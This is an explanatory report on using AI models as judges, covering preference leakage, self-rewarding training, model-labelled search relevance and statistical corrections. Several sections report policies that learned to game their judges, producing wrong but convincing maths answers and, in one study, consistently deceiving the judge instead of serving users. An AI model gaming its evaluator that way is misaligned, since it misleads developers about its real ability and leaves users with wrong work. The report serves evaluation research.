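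The researchers then had three of the models judge answers to other questions. A judge's "correct" verdicts tended to be less reliable for models that shared more of its failures, with a correlation of about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions and 0.45 on maths. Differences in ability may explain part of this. A weak model gives more wrong answers, so more of the answers a judge accepts from it will be wrong, even if the judge treats all models alike. Shared failures also aren't proof of distillation, because they could come from training on the same public text.

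### Tests from 2026

The judges in *Preference Leakage* all date from 2025 or earlier, most from 2024. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* contains the closest test on current models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 examples of feedback for dental hygiene students, and the researchers trained two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the trained models' feedback on seven criteria. The researchers expected that if Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on another Claude model's data, its scores would rise relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew.

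This did not happen consistently. Claude's lead over GPT in correctness, scored from 0 to 1, grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for the Granite student. No criterion showed the expected change in both students.

However, the test could easily have missed leakage. Even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's text, so a student may have picked up the style from the first 1,000 examples. If the judge favoured both students equally, the bias would not show up as growth, and no student was trained on another teacher's text for comparison. The judge was also a newer model from the same family as the teacher, a relationship that produced much less leakage in the earlier experiments.

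Two other studies from 2026 measured family preference without any distillation. *Who Judges Matters* had judges from four families of open models compare answers by smaller or larger members of those families. Its results show why Li and colleagues were right to compare different judges on the same student. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points, and the average across the four families was 6.7.

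In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points compared with the other judges. Most of the leakage that Li and colleagues found between a teacher and its direct students was larger. *Who Judges Matters* also found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge per token, and that accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Imitating a teacher's answers probably makes a student's text more predictable to the teacher too, which would support familiar wording as an explanation for leakage.

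Other researchers have started to design studies that try to avoid the problem. Nahhas and colleagues used a Llama model to label stories for training and a Yi model to evaluate the result. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) excluded models from the teacher's and student's families from its panel of judges, and had the panel check summaries against the original article rather than the teacher's answer. Nahhas and colleagues report results only from the independent judge, so their study doesn't show how much inflation they prevented by using a different model as judge.

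Measuring leakage in current models would require repeating the 2025 design with newer teachers. Two student models with the same base model would learn from different teachers, and then both teachers and a group of people would judge the same answers. The human judgements would show whether teachers that agree are both right or share a preference.

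## Training against an AI judge and then trusting its score

A judge's preferences can reach a model through the training data, as in distillation, or through the reward, when developers train the model to produce outputs the judge scores highly. If developers then measure progress with the same judge, or a similar one, they can't tell from a rising score alone whether the outputs have improved or the model has learned which mistakes the judge misses.

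### Early gains that people confirmed

Training on AI feedback can work well. Lee and colleagues trained some small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on an AI labeller's preferences and others on human preferences. People then ranked the models' outputs on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in conversation.

| Comparison, judged by people | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
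| AI preferences beat the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human preferences beat the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI preferences beat human preferences | 50% | 52% |

On these tasks, the two kinds of training worked about equally well. On a third task, people judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI preferences, 76% after training on human preferences and 64% for the starting model. A model that refused every request would score even higher, so these figures don't show that the answers were useful.

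The labeller matched the human choices on only about 72% of the harmlessness comparisons. Its labels still trained a better policy, which makes sense if many of the errors were random, because random errors weaken the training signal without biasing it.

Lee and colleagues trained a model on its own ratings to give helpful answers, and people preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time.

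These results are stronger evidence than a judge's score would be because the evaluators' opinions did not affect the AI-generated rewards. For example, several of the AI-trained summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original post had not asked that. If the labeller gave this ending higher scores, training would have made it more common, and the labeller's scores would have risen. A person comparing the summary with the post would have had no reason to prefer that ending.

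Human evaluation avoids the circularity only for errors that people don't share with the AI labeller. For example, people also sometimes prefer longer answers, and both kinds of training made the answers longer. Lee and colleagues adjusted for length and still found an improvement over the starting model.

### Models that reward themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B using its own scores of its answers. They first trained it on examples written by people. The model then wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. They repeated this step once with the improved model. The final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became a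 better judge during training.

The judge on AlpacaEval 2.0 was also a model, but it had not supplied the rewards, so its scores are better evidence than Llama's own. The two models may still share some biases. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) then used the reported win rate as a baseline for its own method, which shows how one model-judged result can become the standard for the next.

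The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many self-trained judges still rely on people for inputs such as the prompts, the first round of training or the format of the judgements. None of these inputs indicates whether a particular verdict is right.

Leading developers now use similar methods. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 acted as its own reward model, grading answers against rubrics, and that Kimi K2 learned partly from its own pairwise comparisons.

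Models trained against an AI judge are often evaluated by one too. In *ACE-RL* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters trained on its own reward signals scored 81.8 on WritingBench, which also uses a model to mark the writing. A version trained with a larger judge scored 79.7. The two versions also calculated rewards differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-judgement.

### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

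*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether self-judged progress is real, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the model answered 1,319 new problems, and a program compared its final answers with the correct ones. The program's results were not used in training.

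The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. Someone who saw only the judge's score would have concluded that the model solved nearly every problem.

The rise could have meant that training had made the model a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this by showing the original, unchanged judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were well organised, with mistakes in the arithmetic, and were shorter on average than before, so the model had not just learned to pad its answers.

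A control run differed only in rewarding correct answers instead of ones the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The judge's rewards, not the training method, therefore caused the inflation.

### The gap between the judge's score and the truth

The size of the gap depends on the policy's accuracy and the judge's two kinds of error. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *m* its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

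share accepted = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting the true accuracy *a* leaves

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The first part is the credit that wrong answers receive, and the second is the credit that correct answers lose. In one of Zhou's runs, the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.906 and a false-negative rate of 0.035 after training. With an accuracy of 0.20, this gives

(1 − 0.20) × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035 = 0.725 − 0.007 ≈ 0.72

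The average gap over three runs was 0.735, slightly higher because the false-positive rate comes from the run with the least inflation.

By the same formula, much of the problem existed before training. The false-positive rate was then 0.651 and the gap was already about 0.51, to which training added roughly 0.23. A developer who had tested this judge on wrong answers beforehand would have had good reason not to use it.

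However, testing the judge only in advance would not have been enough to correct its score. Suppose the developer measured both error rates before training, saw acceptance rise to 0.94 and solved the first equation for *a*. They would estimate an accuracy of about 0.92, because the calculation assumes that the judge still rejects a third of wrong answers, when it was by then rejecting fewer than one in ten.

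The judge can accept at most 100% of the answers, so its score can exceed the policy's true accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*. This limit follows from simple arithmetic, although Zhou presents it as a prediction that experiments could refute. It is still useful because it shows that a policy that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from a judge's leniency.

This explains why the gap was much smaller when the policy could reason. In the main experiment, Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning mode and required a short structured answer, which kept its accuracy artificially low. With reasoning on, the policy got about 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap after training was 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them.

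The reasoning result comes from a single run, but the formula suggests that a judge's score is least reliable on tasks the policy usually fails. Those are often the tasks on which developers want training to improve the policy.

### Wrong answers that convinced other judges

A policy trained on one judge's verdicts might learn that judge's peculiarities, which another judge would detect. Zhou tested this by giving the same wrong answers to judges not used in the training. The table gives the share that each accepted in one of the three runs. The panel accepted an answer only if the Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma judges all did.

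| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the original judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three families | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training, though the increase was much smaller for Llama than for the original judge. Some of what the policy learned was specific to Qwen, but much of it also worked on models from other companies.

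The strict panel did little better than Llama alone. If its members had made independent errors, it would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. It accepted 55%, and an average of 65% over the three runs. Requiring agreement helped little because two of the three members accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers and all three tended to accept the same ones.

Zhou also used the panel's verdict as the reward. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted then rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. For Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%. A policy that has to satisfy three judges at once may learn the kinds of mistake that judges in general miss, so a judge from outside the panel is no safeguard either.

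All of these judges had between 4 and 14 billion parameters and gave quick verdicts. Larger judges that work through a problem may reject many more wrong answers.

### Having the judge answer first

Qwen3 4B solved 93% of these problems with its reasoning mode on, so it evidently had the ability to reject most of the wrong answers but didn't use it when judging. Zhou first tried telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

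The repair that worked required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The judge's false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. In a sample with about 90 wrong answers, that means accepting one instead of roughly 64. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked just as well, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

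Zhou concludes that seeing an answer biases the judge towards it unless the judge has already committed to its own. This fits a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths answers after solving the problems separately. But besides changing the order of the steps, the repair replaced the judge's opinion with a strict test of whether two answers match. The ordinary judge also had only a short space for its whole verdict. Zhou's experiments don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

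Using the answer-first method as the reward prevented the inflation. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. However, the policy's accuracy at maths stayed about the same over two short rounds of training.

The method needs tasks with a definite answer. Correct solutions to a maths problem give the same number, so if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. A judge could also write its own travel post about Hawaii, but checking whether the policy's post matched it wouldn't measure quality, because two good posts might not share a single sentence.

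The repair also requires a judge that can do the task. Zhou tested a version of it on programming problems, asking the judge to sketch its own solution before choosing among 16 programs for each problem. No model was trained. When Qwen3 1.7B both wrote and judged the programs without this step, the gap between acceptance and real success was 0.20 for a single program and 0.59 for the judge's choice from 16. The chosen programs worked only 29% of the time, compared with 27% for programs picked at random, so selection alone was enough to inflate the score. Sketching a solution first reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 0.38 to 0.23, but increased it for the 1.7B judge from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the small model's own solutions were wrong.

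The repair also fails when the judge and the policy make the same mistake. In the tax assistant example, M would write down the wrong filing deadline and then accept the policy's answer because it gives the same one. Shared mistakes are most likely when one of the two models trained the other.

### The same pattern with other models

Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. Training on a model's own verdicts can therefore fail in some runs and not in others with an identical set-up, so one run without the failure is weak evidence that a method is safe.

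Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a separate test with policies that wrote out their working in steps. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K with fixed judges of various sizes, testing 12 pairings of a policy and a judge. The judges saw the problem and the worked solution but not the correct answer. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points on average, which could be chance.

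The table shows four of the pairings, all with the 0.5B policy, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest judges, the policy lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems while the score they gave it rose to 100%. Training against the strongest judge in the table neither caused such a loss nor improved the policy. Within each model family, policies fooled larger judges less often. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right until the last line, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

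To see whether better training was possible, Wang also had the program reward correct answers directly. This raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards had probably limited that policy's improvement. The same rewards barely changed the 0.5B policy's accuracy. Its flat accuracy under the 7B judge therefore can't be attributed to that judge, but its collapse under the weaker judges can be attributed to them.

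Wang's logs also show that rising accuracy during training can be a misleading measure of progress. The policies' accuracy on their training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings that Wang examined more closely, the policies had mostly become less varied, more often giving the answer that was already most likely, and their most likely answers were hardly more accurate than before.

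### A good test score for the judge is not enough

Developers usually choose a judge by its agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of outputs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether this agreement predicts how well the judge will train a policy. They used GPT-oss 120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores for answers to general requests. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They also trained some of the reasoning judges on the reference judge's written reasoning.

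Each judge then supplied the rewards for training policies, and the reference judge scored the trained policies. Agreement is measured as Krippendorff's alpha on the fixed test set.

| Judge that gave the rewards | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, immediate score with rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
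| 8B, reasoned but had not learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, reasoned and had learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced policies that did badly, while a much smaller judge with slightly lower agreement produced policies that did well. Nearly every policy received almost the highest possible score from the judge used to train it, so that score did not distinguish the successful policies from the failures.

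The high scores in the last row were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it had learned to consistently deceive the judge instead of doing what users asked. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to catch the behaviour didn't help. The policy, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, also deceived GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, which has different questions and a different judging format, and ranked above Gemini 2.5 in that benchmark's creative writing category.

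One likely reason is that a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit those weaknesses in the imitating judge can then exploit them in the reference judge, much as preferences pass from teacher to student in preference leakage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss 120B come from the same developer, so GPT-4.1's failure doesn't show that an unrelated judge would also have failed. Two other policies that Liu and colleagues trained in the same way scored lower on Arena-Hard.

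The result matters because many studies rely on a second, stronger model to check their policies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, trains policies with various judges and then scores them with GPT-oss 120B, which it uses only for evaluation. This prevents the policies from learning directly from the evaluator's verdicts, but a policy may still have found a weakness that both judges share. Reading a sample of the answers takes little effort and can reveal a problem that two strong judges have missed.

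In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) also found that accuracy on a fixed test did not predict whether training would exploit a judge. Their judges compared the policy's maths answers with a reference, which should be an easy task. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate of two related judges (about 98%) in all three runs, and the less accurate one (93%) in one of three. A judge's rare mistakes matter only if the policy produces the outputs that trigger them, and an ordinary test set may not contain those outputs.

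Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on problems the starting model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and in none of the 12 runs on problems it usually solved. When every honest attempt fails, an answer that fools the judge may be the only one that earns a reward, and training then reinforces it strongly. This is a second reason to distrust a judge's score on hard tasks, which also offer more wrong answers for the judge to accept. But Lyu and colleagues had deliberately planted the exploitable behaviour in their policies. Policies without it showed no exploitation before the experiment ended, so these figures don't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary training.

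### Gains that held up against an outside check

Training against a judge can also produce policies that really are better. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge with about 26 billion parameters to reward Qwen3 1.7B for its solutions to maths problems. The judge was not given the correct answers, but a program used them to score the final policies on MATH500.

| Reward used in training | Correct answers on MATH500 |
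|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

Training against the judge worked as well as training against the answer key, and the judge's average score for the policy never rose above the policy's true accuracy. The results with random rewards show that not just any training would have produced the gain.

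Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the judge, attribute the improvement to its well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. But the ordinary judge also helped, and the difference between the two could be chance. It probably mattered more that both judges were far larger than the policy and could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The policy was also right most of the time to begin with, unlike the one in Zhou's main experiment.

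When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge's reward helped less. The policy reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could also be due to chance. On those problems, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. So even a strong judge overrated the policy on hard problems, although the researchers saw no sign that the policy was learning to exploit this.

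For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the result, the best comparison is with human opinion. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model with rewards that combined an AI judge's rubric grades and overall scores with program checks for requirements such as length limits. In a blind test, three people and four AI judges then compared the model's answers to 150 prompts from before and after training.

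| | Trained model better | Tie | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Majority of AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

People confirmed that the model had improved but saw a clear improvement less often than the AI judges did, mostly because they had more ties. Among the pairs where the majority picked a winner, people chose the trained model 85% of the time and the AI judges chose it 83% of the time. Subtracting losses from wins gives the trained model a lead of 42 points with people and 50 with the AI judges, but with only 150 pairs that difference could be chance. The AI judges may have exaggerated the gain a little, but the result does not resemble what Zhou or Liu and colleagues found.

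The raters were not experts, and Weng and colleagues describe the comparison as a small check, not a full human evaluation. The model's score also rose from 57% to 69% on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, which supports the result of the comparison. Having a program supply part of the reward may also have helped, since persuasive wording doesn't change the result of a check such as a word count.

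A human sample can be used to compare policies before and after training, or to test the evaluating judge on the outputs that training has produced. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested its judge this way because AI judges had supplied both the rewards and the evaluation scores. The three researchers rated 150 responses for harm without knowing which of 11 models had written them, at what point in training, or what score the judge had given. The judge's alpha against the average of two raters at a time was 0.786, compared with 0.807 for the remaining rater. The judge tended to rate responses as less harmful than the researchers did, so they used its scores only to track changes during training, not to measure how harmful a response was.

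## When the reference labels also come from AI

Comparing a judge's labels with human labels can reveal that a policy has learned to fool the judge. The comparison loses much of its value if a model wrote the reference labels, suggested labels to the human raters, or chose which items the raters saw. A judge that makes the same mistakes as that model will look accurate. Researchers who evaluate search engines have publicly debated this since 2023, and both sides have published figures.

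### Relevance judgements

A relevance judgement is a label that records how well a document answers a search query, often on a scale from 0 to 3. Many of the labels researchers use come from TREC, a series of search competitions that the US standards agency NIST has run since 1991. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the procedure. Teams run their search systems on the same queries, NIST pools the top documents from each system, and a person labels every document in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. A typical task takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

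Models are far cheaper than human raters. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of searches that match images with text, used OpenAI's o3 to label 6,554 results for about $6. An expert agreed with 83% of the results o3 accepted, but o3 missed about a third of those the expert accepted.

### The case for model labels

*Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes how Microsoft began using model labels for its search engine Bing. According to Soboroff, the company found them more accurate than those from any third-party labeller.

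The strongest public evidence comes from a 2024 TREC task. The organisers labelled results with UMBRELA, a tool that asks GPT-4o for a relevance grade, and people labelled the results for 27 queries. The rankings of 75 search systems based on the two sets of labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, meaning that only about 5% of pairs of systems appeared in opposite orders. The organisers concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace human ones for measuring whole systems, and that involving people in the labelling brought no obvious benefit.

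Results are similar for other years. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports taus of 0.85 to 0.95 for UMBRELA on five earlier TREC datasets with one common measure of search quality, and 0.77 to 0.87 with another. UMBRELA's kappa with people on single documents was only 0.42 to 0.50. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 did about as well as GPT-4o in the same role, while smaller models did worse.

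Human labels can also be wrong. Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, had five models relabel podcast segments from two TREC competitions. Tau with the human ranking was 0.79 to 0.85 for 2020 but only 0.41 to 0.62 for 2021. Three experts then judged 22 segments that the original assessor and most of the models had graded at opposite ends of the scale. The experts mostly sided with the models, with alphas of 0.71 to 0.86. The sample is small and covers only the most extreme disagreements, so it doesn't show that models are better in general. But a single person had labelled all the segments for each query, so one unusual reading of a query could distort every label for it.

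Results on the Brazilian legal dataset NormasTCU support the same point. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems using each auditor's labels alone and compared each ranking with the one from all four auditors' labels combined. On a measure that rewards putting relevant documents first, tau was 0.92 and 0.94 for two of the auditors but 0.54 for the other two. For the models, it was between 0.81 and 0.92. The two auditors with the lower values had skipped more than a tenth of the documents, which probably explains part of the difference. Someone who can afford only one human labeller may still get a steadier ranking from a good model.

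### Disagreement about the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute the organisers' conclusion about the 2024 task. They point out that *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already found a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 and still advised against giving up human labels. They also argue that weak systems, which any judge can identify, inflate the 0.89. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the human and AI labels put about a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. The system UMBRELA ranked first came fifth under the human labels.

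A researcher's claim to have built the best system depends on how the top systems are ranked. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found that model labels ranked the top systems unfairly. The model labels also often made differences between systems look statistically significant when human labels did not.

Tau would drop somewhat even with excellent labels, because the top systems are close together and there are only 27 queries. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of the disagreement. A second group of human labellers would have shown how much, but the task had only one group.

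Chance is less likely to explain the result of a system that Clarke and Dietz entered to exploit the automatic labels. They pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and sorted them by the results. The system ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels.

### The same model as search engine and judge

A model that can label a document as relevant can also sort search results. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen if every team in the 2024 task used UMBRELA for both. They re-sorted the results of each of the top 60 systems by UMBRELA's grades, using the system's original order to break ties. Then they scored the new lists twice, once with human labels and once with the same UMBRELA labels they had used for sorting.

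| | Original systems | Re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Tau between human and UMBRELA rankings, top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems in opposite orders, top 60 | 8% | 18% |
| Tau, top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Re-sorting improved the systems according to the human labels, so developers have good reason to do it. But once they do, UMBRELA can no longer measure the result. It scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the same systems scored 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

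The inflated scores are more convincing evidence of circularity than the lower taus. Sorting every list by the same grades makes the systems more alike, which makes them harder to rank with any labels. Clarke and Dietz report a tau of −0.40 for the top five, but five systems form only ten pairs, and a random order would produce a tau at least that low about a quarter of the time. The simulation is also an extreme case, because it sorted the results with the same labels later used to score them. A team using another model or prompt would gain less.

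Meng and colleagues tested a less complete overlap. They turned eight re-rankers, models that re-sort search results, into judges. Each judge tended to score its own re-ranker highest, followed by others from the same family. The preference for its own re-ranker is almost automatic, because the same scores decide both the order and the labels, but the preference for others in the family is not. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) looked for a broader effect. According to Clarke and Dietz, it was the first experiment to show that model judges favour search systems built on language models.

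Meng and colleagues also report that two older families of re-rankers gave Rank1, a newer family, much lower ratings than they gave each other. This is weaker evidence of bias because human labels ranked Rank1 lower too. But those labels may have been unfair to Rank1, because between 12% and 29% of the documents in its top-ten results had no human label, and unlabelled documents count as irrelevant. Human labels can therefore also penalise a system for finding documents that earlier systems missed.

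### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff's main objection is that a system gets a perfect score only by reproducing the answer key. If a model writes the key, a better model will lose marks wherever it corrects the first one's mistakes. Soboroff accepts that human keys have the same limit, but their standard is at least the judgement of the people search engines are meant to serve.

The limit distorts results most when one of the competing systems shares the answer key's errors. If a key mislabels the relevance of 10% of documents, a perfect system would match it on 90%, but a system built on the model that produced the key could match it on 100% and score higher. Soboroff expects this to be common, because search developers and evaluators use the same leading models.

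The AI labellers' mistakes also follow a pattern. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found that disagreements between models and people were concentrated in certain kinds of query, such as requests for definitions, policy questions and ambiguous queries. Adding more queries of those kinds would not cancel out the errors.

Soboroff does allow model labels when the labelling model has information that the competing systems lack, for example because it has been trained on human judgements for the test queries. Such labels may also be good enough to use as noisy training data.

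### Conditions for using model labels

Dietz and colleagues, who hold a range of views on the question, conclude that researchers may use model labels if they have recently checked them against human labels and can show that the judge did not influence the systems under test. They recommend reserving one model family for judging, or taking a vote of several models that excludes any related to the system being scored. They also advise checking agreement on single labels as well as on rankings, because in a chatbot study they cite, the rankings matched perfectly while the correlation on individual items was as low as 0.12 on some measures.

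Agreement on old systems may not carry over to new ones, so Dietz and colleagues propose a yearly competition with fresh queries and human labels. Teams would enter search systems, judges, and documents altered to fool both. Organisers could also keep the judge's identity and prompt secret. This would make the judge harder to exploit deliberately, but a team might still choose the same model by chance.

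The design company Canva runs some of its search tests without relevance judgements. A model invents a document and then writes a query that someone might use to find it again. Canva knows the correct result in advance because the query was written for that document. This works only when a search has one right answer, and Canva still tests changes on real users afterwards.

### Model labels inside human data

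Labels that researchers paid humans to produce may also come from a model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. In a follow-up experiment the figure was about 30%, and asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut it by about half. Both experiments involved writing, where pasting in an answer saves a lot of time. Workers who only click on a label have less to gain, although they might still be tempted to use a model if the document is long.

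Suppose a judge agrees with real people on 75% of items and with the model that workers use for labelling on 95%. If 30% of the "human" labels come from that model, measured agreement rises to 81%. Taking the majority label from three workers doesn't remove the problem, because if each independently has a 30% chance of using the model, at least two will use it on about 22% of items.

Models can influence honest workers too. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to follow it even when it was wrong, and they expect fatigue to make this worse. The expert who agreed with every model label in one Brazilian legal dataset may have been influenced in this way. For Quati, another Portuguese-language dataset, researchers assessed a sample of the model's labels by hand, and the kappa was only 0.31. The two datasets differ in subject and method, so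 comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the model's label.

AI labels that a person has reviewed can be as accurate as independent human labels and still be much worse for testing a judge. Suppose a model mislabels 20% of yes-or-no items and a reviewer corrects half of those mistakes, leaving 10% of the labels wrong. If the same model then serves as the judge, it will match 90% of the labels. If a person had labelled the items independently and also got 10% wrong, the judge would have matched only 74%.

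Dietz and colleagues suggest planting wrong labels and rewarding reviewers who catch them, to check whether reviewers are paying attention. This would not help when a model decides which items reviewers see. One procedure in the 2024 TREC task used UMBRELA to filter passages before people judged them. If such a filter removes a relevant passage, reviewers cannot restore it, and an AI judge that makes the same mistake will not score lower for it.

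### Votes of models as the standard

Studies of self-preference often use a vote of models as their reference, as the DBG score and the HealthBench comparison did. The voters' own preferences then affect the result:

measured self-preference = true self-preference − (average bias of the voters towards the judge's answers)

Suppose a judge gives its own answers a 60% win rate and an unbiased judge would give them 50%, so the true self-preference is 10 points. If the reference is the average of three unbiased models, the study will measure all 10 points. If one of the three is related to the judge and gives those answers a 59% win rate, the average rises to 53% and the measured self-preference falls to 7 points. If two are related and both give 59%, it falls to 4 points.

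The error goes the other way if the voters favour the judge's competitor. If all three chose the judge's answers only 44% of the time, the study would report 16 points of self-preference. The method also can't detect preferences that the judge and all the voters share. If they all favoured AI-written text over human text by the same amount, a study comparing the two would find no bias.

Models from the judge's own family tend to make the same mistakes as the judge, so including them among the voters raises its measured accuracy and can make it look less biased than it is. A study that finds self-preference with these voters included has probably understated it, unless other voters favour the competitor. Self-preference may also go undetected, as it did for GPT-oss 120B on HealthBench until the researchers removed its family from the vote.

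## Corrections: human samples, mixed panels and adjusted scores

A developer can use a few hundred human labels to estimate how far off a judge's scores are, and then correct them. Other remedies, such as having several judges vote or changing how a single judge reaches its verdicts, need few or no human labels. They are cheaper, but without human labels nobody can tell whether they have made the scores more accurate or only more alike.

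### Adjusting a score for the judge's error rates

A judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it accepts. Its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects, or 1 minus its false-positive rate. A developer can estimate both from a sample of outputs that people have labelled, and then work back from the judge's score to the true one:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

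*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 66% of a model's answers. The model's true rate of correct answers is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 60%. The same judge would accept only 84% of the answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. The judge overrates models whose true rate is below 75% and underrates those above it, so the raw scores make these two models look closer than they are.

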